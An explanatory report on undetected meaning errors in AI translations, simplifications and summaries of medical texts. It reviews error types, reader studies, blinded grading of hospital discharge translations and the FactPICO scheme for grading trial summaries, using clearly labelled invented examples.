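# Meaning drift in AI translations, simplifications and summaries for readers who cannot check the original

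## Why readers cannot detect errors in a rewritten text

Language models translate, simplify and summarize texts for people who cannot work from the original, such as a patient with discharge instructions in a foreign language or a tenant with a notice written for lawyers. The original is the source, and the model's version is the rewrite. Meaning drift is a difference in meaning between the two that the task did not call for and the reader cannot see. The reader is the person who receives the rewrite and has to act on it. The sender is the person or institution that passes it on, such as a hospital, a court or a relative with a phone.

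People translate around a trillion words a month with Google's products, according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). Much of that is harmless (the most common phrase was "thank you"), but people also use the same tools to translate discharge instructions.

This invented instruction is for a patient on apixaban, a drug that slows blood clotting: "Hold apixaban for 48 hours after the procedure, then resume 5 mg twice daily unless the wound is still bleeding." The rewrites below, also invented, read well, but each would lead the patient to do something the doctor did not intend.

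| Rewrite | Text the patient receives | What the patient does |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into Spanish | Mantenga el apixabán durante las 48 horas posteriores al procedimiento; después, tome 5 mg dos veces al día, salvo que la herida siga sangrando. | Keeps taking the drug for the two days when the doctor wanted it stopped, because *mantenga* means "keep up" |
| Simplification | Do not take blood thinners, such as apixaban or aspirin, for two days after your procedure. Then go back to 5 mg of apixaban twice a day, unless the wound is still bleeding. | Also stops the aspirin that a heart specialist prescribed |
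| Summary | Stop apixaban for 48 hours after the procedure, then restart it. | Restarts on the third day with a wound that is still bleeding |

*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru et al., 2022) describes a real error similar to the Spanish one, from an earlier test of Google Translate on emergency department instructions. An instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient could speak with the kidney doctor became, in Chinese, an instruction to keep taking it.

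### Which changes count as drift

A translation should preserve all of the original's content, but simplification and summarization require changes, which makes their errors harder to define. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) defines simplification as cutting specialized vocabulary and complex sentence structure while keeping the meaning equivalent. It defines lay summarization as adding a step that distils the content. So the invented summary can leave out the dose, which the patient can read on the pill bottle, but it should not leave out the exception for bleeding, because nothing else the patient has would include it.

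Even simplification alone allows several kinds of change. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-year competition in which teams built systems to rewrite medical research abstracts for the public. Three specialists studied how human writers had dealt with difficult terms and settled on five operations. A writer can replace the term with a common one ("heart attack" for "myocardial infarction"), explain it, replace it with something broader ("lab test" for "nucleic acid amplification test"), add a familiar example, or drop it. When two annotators labeled which operation a writer had used, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Ondov and colleagues attribute this to cases where several operations suited the same term. There is no single correct simplification,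 so a checker cannot treat every departure from the source as an error.

They also warn that an added example must not break the assumptions of the surrounding text. The aspirin in the invented simplification breaks them. Describing apixaban as a blood thinner helps the patient, but naming aspirin in an instruction to stop extends the instruction to aspirin.

*ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language summaries tailored to individual readers, breaks each summary into single claims and separates those that restate the source from those that add background or explanation. Each claim that restates the source scores 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and the average is the summary's faithfulness score. Separating the two kinds of claim makes sense because a text written for surgeons will never define "duodenum". The added explanations still need their own check, because an addition like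 the aspirin would appear there.

Faithfulness here means how closely a rewrite's content matches its source, even if the source is wrong. Factuality means whether a statement is true, whether or not it appears in the source. If a doctor mistakenly writes 50 mg instead of 5 mg, a faithful translation keeps the 50 mg. Ondov and colleagues told their annotators to judge faithfulness against the abstract, not general medical consensus, partly to preserve the findings of individual studies and partly because consensus can be subjective.

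*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) formally distinguishes faithfulness errors, which are generated statements that contradict the source, from factuality errors, which are false statements on the topic that contradict general knowledge but not the source. The aspirin example fits neither definition, because the source doesn't mention aspirin and people commonly call it a blood thinner. A rewrite can therefore mislead a patient without containing a false statement or contradicting its source.

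Errors can also be sorted by what happened to the content. An omission leaves something out, an addition puts something in, and a substitution replaces something with content that has a different meaning. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj et al., 2022) applies these categories to simplification under slightly different names and treats them as losses of precision or recall. Precision is the share of the rewrite's content that also appears in the source, and recall is the share of the source's content that is kept in the rewrite.

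The invented instruction has four pieces of content: stop for 48 hours, take the drug afterwards, take 5 mg twice daily, and do not restart while the wound bleeds. The summary keeps two and adds nothing, so its recall is 0.5 and its precision is 1. The simplification keeps all four and adds a fifth, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.8. The translation replaces one piece with its opposite and scores 0.75 on both. Recall and precision do not measure how dangerous an error is. Omitting the dose lowers the summary's recall as much as omitting the exception for bleeding, so people who grade medical translations also rate severity, the harm an error could do if the reader acted on it.

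### Who can check what

Translation research has long distinguished fluency, which is how natural a translation reads, from adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning it carries. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to 1993. Someone who knows only the target language can judge fluency but cannot directly judge adequacy.

The sender of a translation often has the opposite problem. An English-speaking nurse, for example, can read the English instruction but not the Chinese translation. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested tools meant to help senders decide. They asked 73 people who spoke only English whether Spanish translations were safe to pass on to a neighbor. The participants were better at recognizing good translations than problematic ones.

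Clinicians know about this gap. Deng and colleagues interviewed 20 of them in the United States. One obstetric surgeon used Google Translate only for Spanish, because the surgeon could tell whether the Spanish output was right. A family doctor on early-morning rounds spent fifteen minutes on hold for an interpreter for a patient who spoke a rarer language, then used Google Translate "out of sheer desperation". The family doctor needed the tool more than the surgeon did but could not check its output.

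With simplification, the sender is better placed to detect errors. A doctor can read both the clinic note and the plain version, given enough time. The patient may also have both texts but be unable to understand the note. According to *Roles of Health Literacy in Relation to Social Determinants of Health*, a systematic review, clinic notes tend to contain jargon that most patients cannot understand, and even highly educated patients have scored low on surveys of health literacy. Attal, Ondov and Demner-Fushman (2023), in *A dataset for plain language adaptation of biomedical abstracts*, make the same point about people who look up research articles on their own illness. The PLABA competition required systems to rewrite abstracts sentence by sentence. Its organizers hoped this would let readers trace each plain sentence to its origin and check it, but readers can check it only if they understand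 the original sentence.

Unlike readers of a translation or simplification, readers of a summary can sometimes understand the source. But people use a summary to avoid reading the source, and if it omits an exception, nothing on the page prompts them to go back and check, as a strange word might.

### The museum study

Xiao and colleagues ran an experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., to test what ordinary people notice. Of the 517 visitors who took part, 452 gave valid responses. Of these, 63 reported knowing no Spanish, 353 reported knowing some and 36 reported being highly proficient.

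Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, the visitor saw a Spanish message about a place and its English translation, and rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic. The visitor then picked which of two photographs matched the Spanish message, reported how confident they felt, and learned whether the pick was right. The translations were correct in rounds one and four but contained errors in rounds two and three. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor one of three types of error.

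Some visitors saw fluency errors that did not affect the choice of photograph, such as "the children's bros in the library room", where the Spanish had *libros* (books). Others saw adequacy errors, which mostly read as passable English but had the wrong meaning. Each adequacy error had a harmless and a misleading version, and sometimes only the photographs differed between them. For example, *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas* ("I stepped on letters and signs of many languages") was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct photograph showed a floor covered in lettering. It was still the natural choice when the alternative was a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen, but the same mistranslation pointed to the wrong photograph when the alternative was a wall of sticky notes about favorite foreign words. The harm an error does depends on the decision the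 reader has to make, which someone who compares only the two texts may miss.

Visitors who were highly proficient in Spanish noticed all three types of error. Visitors with some Spanish noticed the fluency errors but did not reliably rate either type of adequacy error lower than correct translations. Visitors with no Spanish did not reliably mark down any errors, including the garbled English that English speakers had detected when the researchers checked their material beforehand.

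Misleading errors cut the odds of picking the right photograph roughly ninefold compared with a correct translation (an effect of −2.18 on the log-odds scale in the statistical model). Accuracy fell among visitors with no Spanish or some Spanish, while the highly proficient chose about equally well whatever the translation. People who knew more Spanish were more confident, but the type of error made no significant difference to confidence, so there is no sign that misled visitors felt any less sure of their choice.

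Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without Spanish relied on the translations more because they had no way to assess them than because they believed them. Consistent with this, visitors who encountered misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but the comparison did not help those who could not read Spanish.

Willingness to use the tool again averaged 2.81 out of 5 after fluency errors, 2.90 after misleading adequacy errors and 3.00 after harmless ones. The differences are small. The drop after misleading errors also depended on each visitor finding out at once that the choice had been wrong, and most patients don't get that immediate feedback.

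Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to a hospital. The visitors who knew no Spanish are most like a patient with a foreign-language leaflet, but there were only 63 of them across three conditions, or about 21 in each if they were divided evenly. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to spot errors. The result for the 353 people who knew some Spanish is firmer. Visitors also lost only a point in a game for a wrong answer, whereas someone reading about their own medicine may read more carefully or ask for help. Other features probably made errors easier to spot than they would be in a hospital. People who volunteer for a language study on a museum visit probably scrutinize translations more than most, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. The visitors also had the source in front of them, and half of the translations they saw were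 wrong.

### Why better fluency removes a warning sign

Garbled wording was the only kind of error that visitors with some Spanish could catch, and current models rarely produce it. Ondov and colleagues describe the change in biomedical simplification. Systems built on hand-written rules mostly made grammatical errors and kept the facts straight. The neural systems that replaced them mostly make factual errors, often in perfect prose. In the 2023 round of the competition, by the organizers' count, 98% of the outputs that experts judged were perfectly fluent, and the organizers dropped fluency from the scoring the next year. (Their published averages sit a little awkwardly with that figure. Most systems scored between 87 and 99 out of 100 for fluency, and one scored 18.)

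Awkward prose is a useful warning only if it is more common in texts with errors, and two systems from the first round of judging in 2023 show how weak that link had become. An entry from the team BeeManc scored 92 for fluency and 71 for faithfulness, while one from BoschAI scored 93 for fluency and 94 for faithfulness. A patient given a page from each would have found little in the prose to show which was less faithful.

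Ease of reading can mislead in the same way. Githinji and colleagues compared two language models with human experts on 750 biomedical abstracts. One of the models, Qwen 2.5, produced the easiest text by a standard readability formula, and the human experts produced the hardest. But the experts' text scored highest on automatic measures of similarity to the source, and Qwen 2.5's scored lowest. Similarity scores are only a rough guide to meaning, but the result gives senders no reason to take a smooth, simple text as a sign of a good rewrite.

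In the PLABA competition, the most fluent systems were generally also highly factual. Judges who did not know which texts were human-written rated the best system slightly higher for completeness and faithfulness than they rated biomedical experts' versions on average. Most readers are better off with such a system than with earlier ones. But Ondov and colleagues found that large, convincing fabrications still occurred, even when a system had only one source sentence to rewrite. They worry that people who have learned to trust a mostly accurate system will be badly prepared for these fabrications. Deng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fluent but inadequate translations do not lower people's trust.

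Many of the remaining errors also change very little of the text. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that the main factual problems concerned time, with a wrong date or events in the wrong order in an otherwise largely accurate summary. A lost "may" is just as easy to miss. The medical translator Carol Bereuter came across an AI translation that had turned the Greek letter μ, for micro, into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report, relays her comment to the BBC that such output now sounds entirely legitimate, which makes its errors much harder to spot.

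The same report covers Wikipedia articles that a Swiss non-profit translates with AI. Across 119 articles, editors changed 27% of the AI's text before publication, but only 5 to 6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original. Editors of such drafts spend most of their effort on errors that would not have misled anyone.

Awkward wording may still alert readers to errors where translation is poor. Deng and colleagues point out that quality has improved much faster for widely used languages than for those with less training data, and that people may not adjust their trust when they switch between the two. The family doctor who used Google Translate on early-morning rounds had failed to find the one person who could have caught a mistake, and was using it for the languages in which it was likely to be weakest.

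## Grading medical translations with professional translators

Only people who read both languages can measure how often a hospital's translations go wrong. Usually, professional translators grade machine and human translations of the same texts without knowing which is which. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) ran a blinded study of this kind at Seattle Children's Hospital, published as *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. Its design is worth copying because it used instructions the hospital had given to families and compared the AI with professional translators, who also make mistakes.

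### How to run a blinded study

Instructions that patients receive are harder to translate than model leaflets because busy doctors mistype and abbreviate, so a study that uses only clean leaflets will miss the errors this causes. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019), the early test that found the kidney-medicine error, gives several examples. One doctor typed "low back stain" for "low back strain". An English reader would guess the meaning, but the Spanish and Chinese versions referred to a patch or a spot. In another case "ED", for emergency department, became "education department" in Chinese. Mistakes in the English raised the odds of an inaccurate translation 2.6-fold in both languages.

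Martos and colleagues took instructions of at least 75 words issued between May 2023 and May 2024. They skipped repeat diagnoses so that no single template would dominate, and left out pre-filled parts such as appointment times. This left 34 instruction sets with a median length of 243 words. Most were still fairly tidy because 27 consisted entirely of template text.

Martos and colleagues then cut each set into sections of roughly 30 to 80 words at natural breaks, 148 in all. For each language, two professional translators who had not worked on the translations graded them. They saw the complete English instructions for context, then each section in English beside its translation. The same grader always scored both versions of an instruction, but not consecutively, so a strict grader was equally strict with both. The blinding was imperfect because the AI's text read less naturally in every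 language, and the researchers acknowledge that graders may sometimes have guessed which version was which.

Graders scored each section from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) for fluency, adequacy, meaning and severity. *Machine or Human?* (2017), an earlier study of diabetes leaflets, defines these scores. Adequacy measures how much of the original information the translation conveys, and 75% scores 4. A translation that misleads by adding or omitting something scores 2 for meaning. The invented Spanish version of the apixaban instruction kept three of its four pieces of content, so it would score 4 for adequacy, but it reversed the order to stop the drug, which could easily earn it a 1 for severity.

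Martos and colleagues illustrate each severity score with an error from their study:

| Severity score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | A plan for days when the child feels unwell loses the instruction to take rescue medicines |
| 2 | Impairs care | After surgery, "changes in sensation" becomes "changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | "Limping", a reason to call the cardiologist, becomes unintelligible |
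| 4 | Unclear effect | "Lethargy" becomes "excessive sleeping" |
| 5 | No effect | "On-call" disappears from the description of the doctor to phone |

The paper counts scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. It doesn't specify whether the AI or a professional made each error. A parent would probably notice that "changes in poetry" made no sense, but nothing in the translation would show that the medicines were missing, and the omission is the more dangerous error.

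Some severity scales run in the opposite direction. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a general method for grading translations, graders mark each error, rate it from 1 (negligible) to 5 and explain it in a comment. Another system, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, labels each error critical, major or minor. Anyone comparing results across studies should check which end of each scale is the most severe.

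Graders sometimes disagree, so a study needs a way to handle disagreements. In the Seattle study, each pair of graders first scored six training sets and discussed their differences, then divided the remaining work. If a grader was unsure whether an error mattered clinically, two pediatricians rescored it and agreed on an answer. This was sensible, because a translator can spot a missing symptom but may need a doctor to judge what could follow. But only one translator scored each section, so the study cannot show how often a second would have agreed.

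Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, measured how closely raters agreed. They recruited 42 translators, clinicians and family caregivers, six to eight for each of six languages, who rated translations independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, five of the languages scored between 0.50 (Arabic) and 0.61 (Somali), which the researchers call moderate. Armenian scored 0.77. The AI's Armenian translations were also among its worst, and people probably agree more readily when some of the translations are plainly bad.

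### Setting the margin

Before grading starts, a hospital has to decide how much worse than a professional the AI may score and still be acceptable. This allowance is called the noninferiority margin. If the hospital chose it after seeing the scores, it could pick one that its preferred system met. Martos and colleagues set theirs at 0.2 points on the five-point scale, consulting the hospital's language services staff.

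The test uses the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average scores, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The AI is noninferior if the whole interval lies below the margin of 0.2. The AI passed on Spanish adequacy, where the professionals led by 0.08 and the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.19. The average gap was the same for Spanish meaning, but the AI failed because the interval reached 0.20. Martos and colleagues call the AI inferior on meaning, although a statistician would usually call an interval that reaches the margin inconclusive. The AI clearly failed on Spanish fluency, where the gap was 0.38 and the interval ran from 0.23 to 0.53.

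An AI can also stay within a margin on the average score while making a few dangerous errors. Suppose it matched the professionals on 145 of the 148 sections, but scored 1 for severity on the other three, where the professionals scored 5. The average gap would be only 0.08 and its interval would end at about 0.17, so the AI would pass. A hospital therefore needs a count of serious errors as well as an average score.

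### What the Seattle study found

The AI was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural model that only translates, unlike more general large language models such as GPT-4. The hospital had briefly tried a large language model on two instruction sets per language, but its language staff preferred the translation model's output, and its informatics leaders worried that a large language model might make things up. The results below therefore do not measure the performance of ChatGPT or similar systems.

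The hospital also tried to improve the translation model with its own professionally translated leaflets, including 1,917 in Spanish. In a small blinded comparison, only the Vietnamese version got better. The vendor did not offer this option for Somali.

The table counts texts with at least one clinically impactful error, out of 148 sections and 34 whole sets in each language.

| Language | Sections: AI | Sections: professionals | Whole sets: AI | Whole sets: professionals |
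|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 8 (24%) | 4 (12%) |
| Simplified Chinese | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 30 (88%) | 20 (59%) |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 28 (82%) | 13 (38%) |
| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 33 (97%) | 11 (32%) |

The AI translated 34 instruction sets into Somali, and one had no clinically impactful errors. Strict grading can't explain this, because the same graders found such errors in only 13% of the sections translated by professionals.

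More than half of the instruction sets that professionals translated into Chinese contained an error that could at least delay care. The translators may have done poor work, or the two Chinese graders may have been unusually severe. Because each language had its own graders, it is unclear from the study which explanation is right, and Martos and colleagues warn against comparing languages for this reason. The comparison between AI and professionals within a language is much more reliable.

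### Counting sections or whole documents

A family takes home a whole set of instructions, so an error rate per section understates its risk. In Spanish, 10 of 148 sections had a clinically impactful error, or 6.8%, and a set had 4.35 sections on average. If errors fell independently, the chance that a set contained at least one faulty section would be one minus the chance that every section was clean:

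$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{148}\right)^{4.35} \approx 0.26$$

So about 26% of sets should contain an error, and the graders found one in 23.5% of the AI's sets. The 7% error rate meant that nearly one family in four would have received a page with an error that mattered. Longer instructions carry more risk, and at the same rate, a set with ten sections would have an even chance of containing an error.

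The AI and the professionals had the same rate of faulty Spanish sections, with ten each. The AI's fell in eight of the 34 sets and the professionals' in only four (12%), so the AI's errors affected twice as many families. With so few sets, that difference could easily be chance (P = 0.22). The Spanish result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the AI is as safe as a professional for a whole document.

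The formula treats all sets as equally long, which makes its answer slightly too high. The real sets ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, and one family can receive several errors in a long set. Errors may also cluster for other reasons, such as a translator having a bad day or a specialty using difficult terms. The formula is best for a quick estimate when a study reports only one kind of rate.

In an older study, Khoong and colleagues found potential for significant harm in 2% of the sentences Google translated into Spanish and 8% of those it translated into Chinese. The study's 100 instruction sets averaged about 6.5 sentences each. By the same arithmetic, if the errors were independent, roughly 14% of the Spanish sets and 41% of the Chinese sets would have contained a potentially harmful sentence.

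### Why studies reach different results

Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, report much better results than Martos and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on patient-specific emergency department instructions. In Spanish and Chinese, both tools translated at least 90% of sentences accurately, and the potential for clinical harm was at most 6%. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI in medical interpretation by Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), gives the 6% as a share of whole instruction sets.

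In the Seattle study, even the professional translators made clinically impactful errors in 12% of their Spanish sets, twice Kong and colleagues' highest figure for a machine. Certified professionals are unlikely to be that much worse than ChatGPT-4 in Spanish, so the two studies probably set different thresholds for harm. The Seattle study's threshold was low because it counted any error that might delay care. The 90% accuracy figure is less reassuring for a whole document. If a set had 6.5 sentences and one sentence in ten was inaccurate, about half of all sets would contain an inaccuracy, though most of the inaccuracies might be harmless.

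#### Language

Translations into Spanish score well in nearly every study, while those into some other languages repeatedly score badly. Brewster and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 20 real instructions that doctors at a children's hospital had written as free text. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.6 for professionals, and its Somali translations also did poorly. In an earlier study, *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) asked native speakers of seven languages to judge translations of 20 common phrases. Accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish to 55% in Armenian.

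The amount of text available for training explains much but not all of this pattern. Bengali is usually considered underrepresented online, yet GPT-4o scored 3.6 in Bengali and the professionals 3.5. Chinese text is abundant online, but GPT-4o's Chinese generally scored below the professionals'. Russian accuracy was also surprisingly low. Kokorelias and colleagues give Russian sentence accuracy in Kong's study as about 89% for GPT-4 and 80% for Google, and attribute the lower figures to complicated sentences in the doctors' English. But if the same English sentences were translated into Spanish and Chinese, their complexity cannot fully explain why Russian scored lower. Because the amount of training text does not fully predict quality, a hospital has to test each language it intends to use.

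#### Source text

Some studies use easier texts than others. An earlier study by Brewster's group, published in *Pediatrics* in 2024 and summarized by Medical Xpress (2024), tested ChatGPT and Google Translate on 20 standardized instructions. Both performed comparably to professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole. Standardized text has no typing errors, so results like these may not hold for a doctor's own notes.

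*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, *Western Journal of Emergency Medicine*, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on translations into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. An emergency doctor wrote four instructions for the study, adapted from real ones, each of 65 to 109 words. Across the four main scales, ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79, Copilot 3.60 and Google 3.50. The clearest difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google 3.19, although the paper gives three different P values for the Albanian results.

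The translators' comments are more informative than the averages. Google's Albanian version of an instruction about bleeding in pregnancy turned "dates" into "appointments". Several versions left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English or translated it in a way patients would not understand. The translators also objected to translated drug names, because patients need the English names at the pharmacy.

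None of ChatGPT-4's 12 translations contained an error that the translators rated as potentially harmful, while Copilot and Google each had such errors in three. Twelve translations are too few to show that ChatGPT-4 is safe. A system that made such errors in 22% of documents would still have about a 5% chance of translating 12 without one.

#### Graders

Wu and colleagues had no professional translations for comparison, and one translator graded everything in each language. ChatGPT-4's score of 3.69 for Vietnamese is therefore hard to interpret, because it could reflect a weak translation or a demanding grader. Even professional translations can receive middling scores. Brewster's evaluators gave the professionals' Bengali an average of only 3.5 for overall quality.

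Very good scores have the same problem. For *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues had two doctors and two certified interpreters review Claude Sonnet 3.5's Spanish translations of 100 randomly chosen real instructions. The average severity score was 5.0, the best possible. One reviewer gave one translation a 3 because it translated "concussion" as *conmoción cerebral*, which the team later decided was an acceptable regional variant. The sample is large and the texts are real, so this is good evidence that the model's Spanish was usable. But these reviewers might have given professional translators an average of 5.0 too, and scores this close to the maximum can't show which is better. The team had also refined its prompt on earlier batches of instructions, whereas Brewster and colleagues used a simple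 prompt and took GPT-4o's first answer.

Professional translators are trained to catch subtle changes in wording, while clinicians can better judge the consequences. In Khoong's study, clinicians judged accuracy from backtranslations, which bilingual translators produced by translating Google's output back into English. A second translator checked the backtranslations that the clinicians had marked as inaccurate, in case the backtranslation had introduced the error. Nobody checked the rest, so a backtranslator who repaired an awkward phrase could have hidden a real error.

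In an Australian pilot study, *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used six systems to translate two fictitious palliative care summaries, one simple and one full of jargon. No experts graded the output, which was scored automatically on how closely it resembled a professional translation. Chinese scores were much lower for the complex summary, but several systems scored higher on it in Arabic. Li and colleagues suggest that longer Arabic sentences give a system more helpful context. However, the agency that supplied the professional translations had used AI to draft the Arabic version, so that version may already have resembled machine output. Hospitals therefore have a reason to ask how an agency produces its "human" translations, but the study cannot show how many errors would harm a patient.

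### Which systems experts have tested

The ranking of systems changes quickly. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024), a study of patient instructions in urology, found that ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2% of Vietnamese sentences and Google 10.6%. When Wu and colleagues tested the tools available in September 2024, the two tied in Vietnamese at 3.69. The studies used different texts and graders, so comparing them does not give an exact measure of the improvement, but advice to avoid ChatGPT for Vietnamese would have become outdated.

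Published tests lag well behind the systems in use. Brewster and colleagues generated their GPT-4o translations in December 2024 and published the results in October 2025. *Labadain-MedQA* (de Jesus and Nunes, 2026) covers Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. Two native-speaking health professionals, who did not know which translations were human, scored 100 medical questions and answers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, an average of 4.02 out of 5 and a human translator 4.43. That is a respectable result for a small language with few digital resources, though textbook-style questions are easier to translate correctly than a doctor's hurried note.

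As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an expert-graded test of patient instructions translated by a model released in 2026. The newest models in any comparable study are GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, all from 2025. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, used them to translate 22 public health leaflets into eight languages. The models then translated their output back into English, and an automatic score for similarity in meaning to the original was about as high for Tagalog and Haitian Creole as for Spanish. But on a second automatic score, which compares the output with professional translations, widely used languages did significantly better (0.879 against 0.837), so the gap between languages has not clearly closed. No bilingual expert checked the output, and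 the researchers warn that such scores can miss a wrong dose or a "take" that has become "do not take". The leaflets are also public, so the models may have seen them and their official translations in training.

Current models probably translate better than those the experts graded, but it is unknown how much better they translate real discharge notes into languages such as Somali or Armenian. A hospital that wants to use one will have to run its own study. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (2025) recommends that the hospital's translation team grade a representative sample periodically, such as every month, because full grading takes too long for routine use. This measures the system's overall quality but doesn't alert a doctor to an error in a particular translation. That requires a human reviewer, which US rules mandate for critical documents, or automatic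 quality estimation.

The sample also has to be large enough to support the claim the hospital wants to make. To be 95% confident that fewer than one document in 20 has a clinically impactful error, the hospital would need graders to find no such errors in 59 randomly chosen documents. The professional translators in Seattle would not have met this standard, because they made errors in 4 of 34 Spanish sets.

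## Testing plain-language medical texts for accuracy and understanding

A plain-language medical text has to match its source and make sense to people who could not follow the original. It can do one without the other, so each needs its own test. Experts compare the text with the source, and people like the intended readers answer questions using only the plain-language text.

This invented report of a clinical trial, with an invented summary for patients, can go through both tests.

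> Source: We randomly assigned 312 adults aged 65 or over with atrial fibrillation to a weekly phone call from a pharmacist or a printed leaflet for 12 weeks. The primary outcome was the share of apixaban doses taken. Patients took 91% of doses with calls and 82% with the leaflet (P < 0.001). The number of strokes did not differ between the groups.

> Rewrite: Researchers studied people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. For 12 weeks, a pharmacist phoned them every week about their apixaban, a blood thinner that dissolves clots. People who got the calls took more of their doses and had fewer strokes.

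### Where the answer key comes from

When a careful reader answers questions using the rewrite, the score depends on whether the examiner wrote the questions and answers from the original or the rewrite.

| Question | Reader's answer | Key from the rewrite | Key from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people who got calls take more of their doses? | Yes | Right | Right |
| Did they have fewer strokes? | Yes | Right | Wrong |
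| What did the other group get? | "I can't find that" | No such question | Wrong |

The reader scores two out of two when the answer key comes from the rewrite, but one out of three when it comes from the source. The first score shows only that the rewrite is readable. A hospital that relied on it would approve a text that misinformed a patient about strokes.

When the answer key is based on the original text, a wrong answer could come from an error in the rewrite or from the reader's misunderstanding. Checking each answer against both texts shows which. If an answer matches the rewrite but not the original, the rewrite is wrong. If it matches neither, the reader has misread the rewrite or found it too hard. A second group should answer the same questions from the original, because a score of 60% on the rewrite may be an improvement if readers of the original score 40%.

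### Grading a trial summary with FactPICO

Without a list of what to check, experts will notice different things. Medical researchers already describe a trial by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome, or PICO. *FactPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned these four elements into a grading scheme. Three language models summarized 115 abstracts of randomized trials in plain language, and two fifth-year medical students graded the 345 summaries.

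Each element gets a score from 1 to 4. A 4 means the summary describes the element accurately, and a 3 means the description is vague or somewhat inaccurate. A 2 means the description is severely inaccurate or lacks a critical detail, and a 1 means the element is missing. The guidelines in the published version of *FactPICO* list the critical details, which for the population are the patients' demographics and condition.

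The outcome is what the researchers measured. Graders score each finding separately on a similar scale. They also highlight everything the model added, decide whether it is true, and write down their reasons.

The invented summary might receive these grades:

| Item | Text in the rewrite | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People with atrial fibrillation | 2 | Leaves out that everyone was 65 or over |
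| Intervention | Weekly calls from a pharmacist | 4 | Accurate |
| Comparison | None | 1 | The leaflet is missing |
| Outcome | Doses taken | 4 | Accurate |
| Finding on doses | "took more of their doses" | 3 | Vague, because the reader can't tell more than whom |
| Finding on strokes | "had fewer strokes" | 2 | The source reports no difference |
| Added explanation | "an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke" | True | Helps the reader |
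| Added explanation | "dissolves clots" | False | Apixaban keeps clots from forming or growing |

The two findings average 2.5, and the mean of that and the four PICO scores is 2.7. The missing leaflet scores lower than the false claim about strokes, although the false claim is much more likely to mislead a patient. Graders should therefore rate severity as well, as they do for translations.

Another grader could reasonably give the population a 3, judging that leaving out the age only makes the description vague. The medical students had similar disagreements. Their agreement was 0.80 for interventions but 0.56 for populations and 0.47 for findings (1 is perfect). Agreement on the PICO elements was low at first, so the researchers rewrote the instructions and had the students grade the early summaries again. A hospital that adopts the scheme should plan for a similar round of practice.

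The three models differed in a way that shows why grading for accuracy is not enough.

| Model | Average score (1 to 4) | Reading level compared with the abstract | Summaries with a false addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.53 | About the same | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 3.33 | Almost three school grades easier | 31.3% |
| Llama 2 | 3.00 | Almost three school grades easier | 38.3% |

Of the three models, Alpaca scored highest for accuracy, but its text was the hardest to read. It mostly deleted parts of the abstract and copied the rest, which left little room for error but did little to help a patient understand it. A hospital that looked only at the accuracy scores would have picked Alpaca.

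GPT-4 described outcomes well (3.56) but was weaker on populations (3.12) and comparisons (3.20). One trial compared general advice on healthy eating with personalized advice, which for some participants included a genetic test. GPT-4's summary mentioned the test but not the general advice, so a reader couldn't tell what the trial had compared. Another summary ended by suggesting a morphine injection for "granny or grandpa". The grader accepted that the added information was technically true but marked it as non-factual because it was bad advice. A Llama 2 summary presented the aim of a study in rats as an established benefit. A checklist of trial elements can easily miss this kind of change in certainty.

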